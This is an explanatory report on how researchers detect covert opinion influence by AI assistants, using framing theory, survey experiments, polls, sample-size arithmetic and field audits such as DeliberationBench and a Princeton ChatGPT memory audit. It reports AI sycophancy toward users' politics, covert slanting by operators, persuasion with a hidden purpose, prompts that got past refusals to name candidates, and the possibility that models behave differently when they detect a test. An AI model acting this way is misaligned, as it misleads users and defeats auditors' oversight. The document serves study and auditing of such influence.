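# Detecting covert opinion influence by AI systems with polls, survey experiments and measures of feeling

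## What covert influence is and how surveys measure opinion

Covert influence is a change in people's opinions or feelings that an AI system causes without arguing openly or disclosing a position. Researchers try to detect it mostly with tools from survey research and political psychology, which have studied since the 1950s how the way an issue is presented affects people's judgments of it.

Suppose someone asks an assistant about a proposed regulation that would make online lenders check a borrower's income before granting a loan. One answer emphasizes compliance costs, such as the paperwork for each application, the staff that small lenders would have to hire, and the extra days a borrower would wait. Another emphasizes consumer protection, such as keeping people from taking on debts they can't repay and making lenders answer for bad loans. Both answers can be entirely true. Camargo (2026),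 in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, calls these the burden frame and the safeguard frame, and points out that a system can tilt a reader toward one of them without inventing anything, simply by including certain facts, examples and descriptions more often than others.

Covert influence can occur without anyone intending it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) separates persuasion, which can work through reasons that a person consciously weighs, from manipulation, which often hides the influencer's aims or exploits emotional and cognitive weak points. Covert influence overlaps with manipulation but also includes latent bias, a slant in a model's ordinary output that no user or operator asked for. An operator could also add a slant on purpose. Camargo describes how a provider might make a model more likely to use a favoured frame while it is running, without retraining it, though the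 paper is conceptual and offers no evidence that any large provider does so. The reader gets the same answer whether or not the slant is deliberate, and seldom notices it. *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites earlier work in which opinionated writing assistants shifted people's later attitudes, often without their awareness.

### Framing

*Framing* (Entman, 1993) gives the standard account of how true statements can tilt a reader. To frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A writer can make a fact salient by placing it early, repeating it or tying it to a familiar symbol. Frames typically define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgment and suggest a remedy, though a given text may do only some of these. In the burden answer about lenders, the problem is cost and the cause is the regulator, so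 the obvious remedy is a lighter rule or none. In the safeguard answer, the problem is unpayable debt and the cause is careless lending, so the remedy is the rule itself. Readers can infer either remedy even if the answer doesn't state it.

Entman argues that what a text leaves out matters as much as what it includes. Journalists, he writes, can follow every rule of objective reporting and still convey one dominant frame, because a few scattered opposing facts do not challenge it. Similarly, an AI assistant that spends four paragraphs on a regulation's compliance costs and closes with a line about consumer protection has mentioned both sides, but most readers will remember mainly the costs.

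Framing research has grown into two literatures, one on equivalency framing and one on emphasis framing, as Druckman (2001) calls them in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*. Equivalency framing changes the wording of a single fact, as when an economist reports 95% employment instead of 5% unemployment. Emphasis framing presents different facts or considerations about the same issue.

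The best-known equivalency experiment is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), which asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% took the certain option. A separate group of 155 chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% took the certain option. The result has held up well. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, cites one pooled analysis of more than 40 studies in which 63% chose the certain option under the "saved" wording and 41%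 under the "die" wording. He also describes a version in which the certain option stated both that 200 people would be saved and that 400 would die, and there the effect disappeared. This fits Entman's point about omission, since the wording changed people's choices only when it left out half of the outcome.

The lending example is a case of emphasis framing, and so is most political argument. In Druckman's example, people tend to support public spending on the poor when a survey question presents it as a chance for the poor to get ahead, and tend to oppose it when the question presents it as a cause of higher taxes. Brugman (2025) reports in *Equivalence and emphasis frames* that about nine in ten frames in political-communication experiments are emphasis frames.

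The difference affects what a result means. When two wordings are logically equivalent, a gap between the groups looks like inconsistency. Brugman reports a caveat, however. A speaker who says that two-thirds of voters back a policy, rather than that one-third oppose it, hints at their own view, and listeners may reasonably use the hint. When the emphasis differs, the readers have learned different things. Someone who hears for the first time what the lending rule would cost small firms, and then likes the rule less, may be reasoning well. Druckman concludes that citizens mostly use frames competently, with some isolated exceptions. A measured shift in opinion therefore shows that the assistant's selection of facts moved people, which is what a study needs to detect, but it does not prove that the assistant tricked anybody. The size of the shift cannot show whether the selection was fair.

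A frame in a text does not guarantee an effect on its readers. Entman warned that salience depends on what the reader already believes, and a recent experiment in which chatbots framed defence spending in terms of values fits his warning. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) reports that moderate and slightly conservative participants were the most susceptible, while conservatives who met the bot arguing for cuts more often derailed the conversation or rejected the framing. An auditor who finds a slant in an assistant's answers therefore still has to ask people what they think to learn whether the slant affects their opinions.

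### Three ways of asking

In a survey experiment, such as Tversky and Kahneman's study, researchers randomly assign each respondent a text or conversation before asking the questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, party, income, temperament and every other trait, including those the researchers never thought to measure. If the groups then answer differently, the cause is either what they were given or chance, and statistics can estimate how large a difference chance alone could plausibly produce. However, the setting is artificial. Tversky and Kahneman's students filled in short questionnaires in a classroom, whereas a person using an assistant at home picks the subject, asks follow-up questions, skims, and may have forgotten the answer within days.

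An opinion poll questions a sample of people to describe a whole population at one time. Pollsters choose respondents at random so that the sample resembles the country. If support for the lending rule falls from 54% to 46% over a year, polls can detect the fall, but they can't show whether the assistant, a lobbying campaign or a scandal at the regulator caused it. Pollsters also have to keep their wording fixed, because a question frames an issue just as any other text does. Druckman cites surveys from the mid-1970s in which 44% to 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, while about 22% would "forbid" it.

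An affect measure records feeling, such as how warm people are toward a group, what mood they report, or how emotional their writing is. It can pick up changes that questions about belief miss. A reader of many burden-framed answers might still believe that income checks prevent bad loans but grow steadily more irritated with regulators. Researchers also can't safely infer how that person would vote on the rule from colder feelings toward regulators. Even outcomes that seem closely related can respond differently to framing. Kühberger cites a pooled analysis of framing in food marketing that found a large effect on people's attitudes to the products and almost none on their intentions.

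### Effect size, chance and the number of people

Researchers need a common unit to compare results across scales as different as a yes/no vote and a 100-point rating of warmth. They use the standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of answers around their average. An effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by that spread. If answers on a seven-point scale have an SD of 1.5 points, and the burden group averages 0.3 points lower than the safeguard group, the effect size is 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2 SD. For a yes/no question on which the public splits about evenly, the SD is about 50 percentage points, so 0.2 SD is a gap of about 10 points, such as 45% support against 55%. Kühberger estimated the effect in the disease problem at about 0.6 SD, which is very large by the standards of political framing. *Real, but Limited*, by Amsalem and Zoizner, pooled 138 political framing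 experiments and found that framing has an effect, but a limited one.

Two groups that read identical texts would still differ a little because they contain different people. This difference, called sampling error, shrinks with the square root of group size. For two groups of *n* people each, the typical chance gap between their averages (the standard error) is √(2/*n*) standard deviations (SD). In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, the standard error was about 5 percentage points and the observed gap was 50, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. With 100 people per group, the standard error is 0.14 SD, and chance could easily hide a true effect of 0.2 SD.

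By convention, researchers count a difference as statistically significant if chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. That requires a gap of 1.96 standard errors. But an experiment whose true effect is exactly 1.96 standard errors will reach significance only about half the time, since sampling error pushes the observed gap below the line as often as above it. The probability that a study finds an effect of a given size, if the effect exists, is the study's power. Most researchers aim for 80%, and to get there the true effect must lie another 0.84 standard errors out, at 2.80 in all. That value is the smallest detectable effect. Setting the effect size *d* equal to 2.80 × √(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives a rule of thumb:

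people needed per group ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

Detecting an effect of 0.2 SD requires 15.7 / 0.04, or about 390 people in each group and 780 in total. A researcher who recruited only 100 per group would miss this effect about seven times in ten, and might then report that the assistant had no influence. Because the rule divides by the square of the effect size, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

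| Effect size (SD) | Gap on an evenly split yes/no question | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | about 30 points | 44 |
| 0.2 | 10 points | 390 |
| 0.1 | 5 points | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 2.5 points | 6,280 |
| 0.02 | 1 point | 39,250 |

The same rule also gives the smallest effect that a given sample size can detect. With 1,000 people per group, that is √(15.7/1,000), or about 0.125 SD. All these figures assume two equal-sized groups with a similar spread of answers, and a single comparison between them.

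### Why framing is harder to detect than a message

A campaign advertisement is a single text with a date, so a researcher can show it to a random half of a sample and look for movement in the polls after it airs. An assistant's framing has no such text, because every user gets a different answer, fitted to a different question. Camargo contrasts framing with censorship, where the forbidden words never appear and an outsider can sometimes find the limits of what the system will produce. A system that only favours the burden frame will still give safeguard answers some of the time. Any one burden answer may also be a fair response to the question, since a small lender who asks what the rule would cost ought to hear about costs. The tilt therefore exists only in the proportions across many answers.

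Whether slight nudges add up over many conversations is disputed. Camargo argues that an effect close to zero for each person may become substantial across a very large number of users. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) raises the possibility that when AI systems pass text to one another, some frames survive repeated rewriting better than others, which would slant the information reaching people even if no system advocated anything. But the paper also cites earlier framing research that found that a frame's strength matters more than how often people encounter it, and that weak frames do not move opinion at all. If that holds for AI assistants, even many slight nudges may have little effect. The hypothesis that small effects add up is hard to test. A shift of one percentage point among ten million users would be a net change of 100,000 people, but by the rule above, an experiment would need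 about 39,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it.

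## Choosing the baseline and the outcome

To measure an assistant's influence, a researcher must first decide what the comparison group will read or discuss. The researcher must also decide which answers to compare, because an assistant might change how much people care about an issue without changing their position on it.

### Influence compared with what

Suppose 47% of people support the lending rule after discussing it with an assistant. The table gives invented figures for five groups a researcher could compare them with.

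| Comparison group | Support in that group | Apparent effect of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the rule | 54% | lowers support by 7 points |
| Encyclopedia entry | 49% | lowers support by 2 points |
| Another assistant | 47% | none |
| Briefing from a human expert | 44% | raises support by 3 points |
| Balanced group discussion | 51% | lowers support by 4 points |

The assistant and its users are the same in every row, but the assistant looks opposed to the rule when compared with the first group and in favor of it when compared with the expert.

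If the comparison group gets no information on the topic, the measured effect includes everything people got from the assistant, even facts that any fair source would have given them. Researchers often have this group chat with an AI about something unrelated, so that both groups spend time with a chatbot. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) instead gave the comparison group information cards that favoured one side, while the chatbot also argued for one side. Their experiments at Google DeepMind included 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The difference between the groups therefore measured what a conversation adds to slanted reading, which is narrower than the chatbot's total influence.

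At least one experiment on AI framing has used Wikipedia as its baseline. An encyclopedia seems a more natural standard, but Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for the foundation that hosts Wikipedia, warn in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* that there is no "neutral" corpus to use as a baseline. Wikipedia's policy asks editors to represent the views in reliable sources in proportion to their prominence, so if most published sources criticize the lending rule, a good article on it will read as critical too. Article length can also mislead. Earlier research traced differences between English Wikipedia and Britannica on US politics to Wikipedia's longer articles and wider range of topics rather than its tone.

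Using another assistant as the baseline hides any slant that the two share. *Large language models are often politically extreme* avoids this by comparing 31 models with legislators, judges and a representative sample of US voters. The models' average leaning was small because their strong views on particular topics offset each other, so a researcher has to choose the topics as carefully as the baseline.

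A human expert is a sensible baseline if the worry is that people now ask a machine what they used to ask an adviser. The choice of expert matters, though, because a banking lawyer and a debt counsellor would brief someone differently on the lending rule. Most existing comparisons of AI with people also involve persuaders, who are poor stand-ins for an expert trying to explain. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, cite work in which AI models outperformed political consultants and people paid to persuade.

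Before the June 2024 European Parliament elections, Damião, Almeida and colleagues put neutral questions such as "Who should I vote for" to search engines and chatbots in five countries and counted how often the answers named each political family (*Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, 2026). ChatGPT named the radical right more often than polls or past election results would predict, but no more often than the news media did, so whether it looks slanted depends on the baseline. Google's share of radical-right mentions exceeded all three baselines: polls by 30 points, past results by 32 and media coverage by 17. The choice of baseline matters less when a system departs from every reasonable one in the same direction. The chatbot findings are less certain because they rest on only 128 answers for the European elections, and the researchers did not record whether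 mentions were favourable.

None of these baselines is neutral. Giving all parties equal space favours tiny ones, following past results favours incumbents, and following the press reproduces its habits. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that true political neutrality is unattainable and offers eight ways to approximate it, each with its own trade-offs. A researcher should therefore name and defend the baseline before collecting any data. Otherwise, they could run all five comparisons in the table and report whichever gap they preferred. Running all five also raises the risk of a false alarm. If an assistant matched every baseline exactly, five independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 23% of the time, or somewhat less often if all the tests reused the same assistant group.

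### DeliberationBench

The most developed defense of a baseline uses the views people reach after balanced discussion. In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, organizers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants then talk in small groups with people who may disagree, question competing experts, and answer the same survey again. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes the change between the two surveys as a standard for AI influence. If conversations with a chatbot shift opinion in a similar pattern, that is some reassurance about the chatbot.

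The baseline comes from four US deliberative polls, held from 2019 to 2023, with 2,460 participants in all. The polls covered 65 policy proposals in 12 topics. The proposals include a wealth tax, ranked-choice voting and an end to greenhouse gas emissions from coal by 2035, and 36 of them concern chatbots, such as how human-like they should be.

For the AI side, the researchers recruited 4,088 US adults through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. They randomly assigned each person a topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. They also randomly assigned three-quarters of the participants to discuss their topic and one-quarter to chat about travel. Everyone rated the proposals in their topic from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. The researchers didn't tell the models to persuade anybody. They told the models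 discussing policy only to keep their names and makers secret, so the experiment tested roughly what these models do by default. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

About 44% of the people who discussed their topic said the chatbot had changed their views. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 points on the chatbot proposals. Those averages count movement in either direction, and people rarely give exactly the same answer twice, so part of the movement is noise.

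The main test was whether, across proposals, the average shift after AI conversations was positively correlated with the average shift in the original deliberative poll. It was, both for the political proposals (*p* = 0.02) and for the chatbot proposals (*p* = 0.01). The *p*-value is the probability that chance alone would produce an association at least that strong, so it doesn't measure how closely the two sets of shifts match. Hewitt and colleagues note that noise in both data sets probably makes the match look weaker than it is.

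The travel group showed no significant association (*p* = 0.46 and *p* = 0.26), which suggests that discussing the topic mattered and merely chatting with an AI did not. But the travel group was a third the size of the other group, so its averages were noisier, which weakens this evidence.

The match did not extend to the spread of opinions. On the political proposals, deliberation had reduced the standard deviation of people's ratings by 0.13 points, whereas AI conversations increased it by 0.11. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls and hardly changed after AI conversations (+0.03). One possible explanation is sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, but the researchers did not test it. The increase in spread also did not differ significantly from the travel group (*p* = 0.07).

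The six models had very similar effects. They differed significantly on only one of the 12 topics, US emissions targets, and that difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for running 12 tests. Participants rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most measures of quality. However, only about 43 people discussed any given topic with any given model. By the rule of thumb for sample size, two groups of 43 are enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.6 SD, as large as the effect in the disease problem. Measuring the same people before and after makes somewhat smaller differences detectable, but the study could easily have missed a model with a moderate slant on one topic.

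### Does a match with deliberation make influence legitimate?

The standard depends on deliberative polls changing people's minds for good reasons. *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, a later essay by Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt for the Cosmos Institute, states the assumption that the changes come mainly from new information, reflection and discussion. The researchers also have to assume that a different random sample would have changed its views in much the same way. Critics of deliberation doubt the first assumption, arguing that less privileged participants tend to defer to more privileged ones. The organizers' choice of briefing materials also shapes the result. The standard can also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration, where the relevant facts had changed since the last poll.

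Even if all of this holds, a chatbot could move people to the same conclusion as a deliberating group by giving them bad arguments or only one side of the case, and a match between the two would not reveal this. Kroner Dale and colleagues accept this objection and limit their claims accordingly. They treat a match as a first reason for reassurance and a correlation of zero or below as a cause for concern. They don't want developers to train models toward a higher score, and they recommend using the benchmark alongside tests of whether a model leaves people with true beliefs and represents diverse views fairly. They also acknowledge that a chatbot might sometimes influence people better than a deliberative poll would, so someone has to examine each large divergence individually.

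A poor score on DeliberationBench can be a useful warning of covert influence, but a good score is weak evidence against it. The score is a correlation across 65 proposals, so it might hardly change if an operator slanted a model's answers on only one of them, such as cutting the corporate tax rate. If the slant ran in the direction that deliberation had already moved people, the score could even improve.

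### Which outcome to measure

The choice of outcome matters as much as the baseline. Without the results on spread, someone who recorded only average positions would have concluded that AI conversations resemble deliberation. At least six outcomes are worth considering.

The usual outcome is the average position, which can stay the same while people move in opposite directions. The spread of positions captures some of that movement. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of deliberation, breaks opinion change down further, into whether people moved relative to one another, whether the group became more or less dispersed, and whether people with extreme views softened them.

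The importance of an issue can change even when nobody's position does. A person who keeps hearing about compliance costs may oppose the lending rule as much as before but now base their vote on it. Damião and colleagues cite evidence that the visibility of parties and issues affects how people vote regardless of the tone of the coverage. Feelings toward groups, such as regulators or lenders, are another outcome to measure. A change in what words mean to people is harder to detect, because respondents may give the same answer to a question they now understand differently. The last outcome is behaviour, such as signing, donating or voting.

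| Outcome | Survey experiment | Panel | Repeated opinion poll | Affect measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average position | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the net shift is large enough | No |
| Spread of positions | Yes | Yes, including who moved | Yes, but not who moved | No |
| Importance of the issue | Yes, soon after exposure | Yes | Yes, by asking for the country's most important problem | No |
| Feelings toward groups | Only with an affect measure included | Only with an affect measure included | Only with an affect measure included | Yes |
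| Meaning of words | Only with questions about meaning | Only with questions about meaning | Rarely | No |
| Behaviour | Yes, if people can take a real action | Yes, from reports or records | Only what people say they did or will do | No |

The table omits audits, which examine only a system's output. With every other instrument, researchers have to include the right question from the start. If a survey covered only the lending rule, they can't use it later to measure a change in warmth toward regulators.

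### Does a change of attitude predict behaviour?

Most studies of AI persuasion measure attitudes and leave readers to assume that behaviour follows. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested that assumption in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. AI models tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as child poverty, facial recognition or electoral reform. The researchers counted only people who finished signing on a separate website, which required their name and email address. The comparison group talked with an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling. The models had instructions to hide their persuasive purpose, but they argued for a side, so the effects are likely to be larger than those of ordinary framing.

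Conversations with the chatbot raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 points in the second, where support for the petition also rose by 0.15 SD. But the versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effects on attitudes and on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero.

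These correlations come from very few data points. With 15 conditions, a correlation has to reach about 0.51 to be significant, and with eight, about 0.71. The eight strategies also produced similar gains in signing, between 16.2 and 23.7 points, which leaves little variation for attitudes to predict. The experiments therefore can't rule out a moderate link.

Other evidence from the same experiments does suggest that attitudes and behaviour respond to different things. Supplying facts about the issue was the best strategy for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, whereas signing rose mostly among people who did. A survey of attitudes could easily miss the effect on existing supporters. If an assistant's answers made supporters of the lending rule more likely to write to their representative,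 average support might not change. However, the participants were paid and the actions took little effort. Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that voluntary users may not give a persuasive chatbot the same attention.

### Informing and steering

Covert framing often falls between honest persuasion and manipulation, so it is hard to tell from a survey whether an assistant informed people or steered them.

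Two people might both lower their rating of the lending rule from 6 to 4. One heard a full account of its costs and protections and decided that the costs were too high. The other heard only about the costs. Their survey answers are identical, and a larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the same drop.

According to *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026), randomly assigning people to a type of conversation identifies the effect of the assignment, but without further assumptions it doesn't identify the effect of what was actually said. In the paper's example, a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll are both assigned to an uncivil chatbot. They may have very different conversations, partly because of traits that also affect their opinions.

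To tell informing from steering, a researcher needs evidence beyond the shift in opinion. One option is to test what people learned. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) measures political knowledge separately from people's confidence in their understanding. For the lending rule, the test would need questions on both costs and protections, because a one-sided answer would also increase knowledge of the side it presents. Another option is to give people the omitted facts afterwards and ask their opinion again. If the shift disappears, the omission probably caused it.

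Counting manipulative phrases in the transcripts is not a substitute for measuring changes in people's beliefs or behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much either changed.

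## Checking what the system says to real users

Before surveying anyone, a researcher needs to know which way the assistant leans, on what subjects and for whom, which an audit can establish. Without an audit, a researcher surveying people about the lending rule has to test for movement in either direction on every outcome, and each extra comparison adds to the risk of a false alarm. The survey could also miss real influence. Suppose an assistant stresses the rule's burdens to people who dislike regulation and its safeguards to people who favour it. Its answers are balanced on average, so average support for the rule may not change, even though each group has heard a one-sided account.

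### Choosing questions and askers

An audit should use questions that people really ask. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a West Virginia man who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually votes Republican, except when the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement, and that he is on the left on immigration. Many published audits instead give a model a political questionnaire, often with lettered answers, and report where it lands on a left-right scale.

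Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested how much such results depend on who seems to be asking. They gave six models the 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed most. When the models had no information about the asker, their answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions, depending on the model. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

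Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the models tailor their answers to an assumed asker, and that by default they assume an auditor. Asked to describe the likely asker, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of 353 answers, often citing the multiple-choice format. The claim about the default asker is the weaker one, because introducing the asker as an ordinary American or a retiree moved the answers less than a tenth as far as introducing a conservative Republican did. If the models leaned left mainly because they were tailoring their answers to an academic, introducing an ordinary American should have moved the answers more.

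A model's political answers can also depend on how a question is worded. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for seven open-weight models, whose parameters are public, and in 4.2% of pairs for three closed models.

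A system can adapt its answers to a user's politics in subtle ways. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), US researchers put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. The Polish weekly *Polityka* gives an example from that study in its article *Wiemy, jak AI reagowała na wybory w USA*. Asked about US health care, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to the facts, but it stressed wider access and affordability to a self-described Democrat, and market solutions and lower costs to a self-described Republican.

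To check what the system says about the lending rule, an auditor might start with a plain question such as "Is the new income-check rule a good idea?" and rewrite it in the words each side of the debate uses. The auditor might then ask every version with and without a remark such as "I run a small loan company" or "I'm behind on my payments".

### Querying the product

Researchers usually send their questions through an application programming interface (API), which lets software query a model automatically. But most people use a chat product, in which the company adds hidden instructions, safety filters, web search and a memory of past conversations. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts through both channels within seconds of each other, for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. On average,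 the APIs were 3.4 percentage points more accurate and 2.1 points more consistent across repeated runs. The largest gap, 28 points, was on a test of sycophancy, where the chat version of Claude Haiku 4.5 was more likely than the API version to side with whoever was telling the story.

Adding publicly circulated copies of the companies' hidden instructions barely changed the accuracy gap between the API and the product, so an auditor can't count on reproducing the product through the API. However, Wang and colleagues could not confirm that both channels ran the same model, and they measured mostly accuracy, not political slant.

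Before the 2026 midterm elections, a design studio called Convovo asked AI models through their APIs which candidate to vote for in nearly 500 races, and told them not to hedge. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol the Democrat in 97%. The consumer versions of Grok and ChatGPT declined to choose when asked the same question, and OpenAI objected that the API does not reflect what its users experience. The study's leader replied that simple prompts could get around the refusals and produced largely the same picks.

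The API and the website do sometimes give similar answers. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports a similar objection from Anthropic to a study of chatbots' errors about voting, but the nonprofit behind the study had compared Claude's answers through both channels and found them comparable. The cheapest sound procedure is probably to run a large audit through the API and repeat a random sample of it in the product. Auditors can use the same check on assistants inside other products, such as tools that edit people's social media posts.

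### Repeating each question

Assistants vary their answers, so a single reply that emphasizes burdens is weak evidence of a tilt. Suppose a balanced assistant would open with costs in 50% of its answers about the lending rule, and the audited assistant does so in 60%. With 20 answers, the standard error of that share is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 11 percentage points, so chance could easily hide the 10-point tilt. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the tilt must equal 2.80 standard errors, which takes (2.80 × 0.5 / 0.10)², or 196 answers. Comparing two versions of the assistant takes about 390 answers from each, the same number needed per group when comparing two groups of people.

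An auditor who wants to describe how the assistant treats lending in general should spread the 196 answers over many questions, because answers to a single question show only how the assistant handles that question. The auditor should collect at least two answers to each question to measure how much the replies vary by chance.

Results also go out of date. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT models to see whether the models encouraged delusional thinking. When they tested the same API model again two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed. An audit done in spring is therefore a poor guide to what people surveyed in autumn have been reading.

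### Rating the answers

Raters shouldn't know which system, user or setting produced an answer, since a rater who expects a slant tends to find one. The auditor should also remove formatting that could reveal the source. For the lending rule, raters could place each answer on a scale from "strongly favours the rule" to "strongly opposes it". The auditor can then record features that need less judgment, such as how many costs and protections the answer lists, which come first, and how many words each side gets.

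Few teams can afford to have people read thousands of answers, so most use another language model as a judge. They then need to compare a sample of its ratings with ratings by people, ideally people with different politics. How well raters agree depends on the task. When Wang and colleagues checked their automatic marking of mostly right-or-wrong answers by hand, they agreed with it 98.7% of the time. Kirgis and colleagues had two research assistants grade the chatbot's behaviour turn by turn, a task closer to rating slant. The two assistants' grades correlated at only 0.41 across eight separate behaviours and at 0.52 for the overall scores, and each assistant agreed more closely with the AI judge than with the other assistant.

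Rating errors can hide a slant. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.41 because each adds independent noise, a true difference of 0.20 SD between two sets of answers will appear as about 0.13 SD in a single rater's scores (0.20 × √0.41). Averaging the two raters' scores raises this to about 0.15 SD. A rater with a consistent lean makes every answer look slanted the same way. This distorts any claim that a system leans left or right overall, but the lean mostly cancels out when the same rater compares two settings of one system. Using judges from two companies helps only if the judges don't share a lean.

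### The Princeton audit

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), describes a field audit that used most of these steps. The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users who said they were US citizens, in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. The audit ran from 31 October to 3 November 2026, just before the midterms. Participants first reported their party, ideology, feelings toward each party and voting intention, which the researchers did not pass to ChatGPT. They then installed a browser extension that sent a set of questions through their own accounts and recorded the replies. Political scientists had chosen the questions, which covered Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, voting advice and local election news.

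The extension sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. With memory on, the answer could draw on the user's earlier conversations. Two AI judges, one made by Anthropic and one by OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing the memory setting.

The repeated answers separate the effect of memory from chance. In an invented example, one user's two memory-off answers are rated −1 and 0, and the two memory-on answers are both rated +1. The memory-off answers differ from each other by 1 point through chance. The four possible pairs of one memory-on and one memory-off answer differ by 1.5 points on average, so memory accounts for the extra half point. CITP found an extra difference of 0.12 SD (*p* < 0.001), or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale.

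That figure shows only that memory changed the slant, not in which direction. A separate comparison found that turning memory on moved answers 0.10 SD toward the participant's own party (*p* < 0.05). These SDs describe the spread of ratings given to answers, so they aren't comparable with effect sizes from persuasion experiments, whose SDs describe the spread of people's opinions.

Almost none of the slant was explicit. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Personalised answers also did not differ substantially in tone or in the sources they cited. CITP concludes that the difference seems to lie in what the answers emphasise. An audit that scored only tone or counted only endorsements would have found that memory made no difference. But CITP inferred the difference in emphasis by elimination, and a direct count of the considerations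 in each answer would be stronger evidence.

From 11 to 14 November, the researchers repeated the audit with 167 users in the same states. They put questions in the past tense where that made sense, such as "Who should I have voted for?" CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) gives the results of both rounds.

| Measure | Before the election | After the election |
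|---|---|---|
| Extra difference in slant due to memory | 0.12 SD | 0.16 SD |
| Movement toward the user's own side | 0.10 SD (*p* < 0.05) | 0.08 SD (*p* = 0.07) |
| Voting-advice answers that named a candidate | 2 of 576 | 34 of 616 |
| Average distance from neutral | 0.71 points | 0.66 points |
| Answers rated roughly neutral | 30% | 36% |

The shift toward the user's side is nearly the same in both rounds, although only the first is statistically significant at the 5% level. Of the 34 recommendations, most of which favoured Democrats, 17 appeared with memory on and 17 with it off, so personalisation did not cause them.

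Memory accounts for only a small part of the answers' distance from neutral. On news questions that the researchers asked in both rounds, the answers averaged about −0.9, well toward the Democratic side. The cause could be a lean in the assistant, a lean that the two judges share, or the news itself, since an accurate account of events can favour one party. The follow-up post doesn't mention checking the judges' ratings against people's, so the comparison between memory settings is more trustworthy than this overall average.

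CITP calls both sets of results preliminary and warns that the numbers may change as it refines its methods. The participants were volunteers willing to install the extension, and they sent prepared questions, not their own. Even with memory off, ChatGPT can often access a user's name and general location, so the comparison may understate how much answers vary between users. A separate project at MIT has also found that answers vary by user. Its researchers think it is too early for definitive conclusions about systematic bias, Hsu reports in the New York Times article *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*.

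### When the system recognises a test

An assistant may behave differently when a question looks like a test, either because its training rewarded especially careful answers to such questions or because its operator added special handling for well-known ones. An audit could then find balanced answers while ordinary users get slanted ones. The descriptions that Törnberg and Schimmel collected show that models can detect such cues, although they don't show that any model hides a slant from auditors.

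The best safeguard is to sample real accounts, with ordinary phrasing and the histories that users have built up. Wang and colleagues instead created new accounts and turned memory off to isolate the difference between the two channels. That design suits their comparison, but it can't show what a particular kind of user sees.

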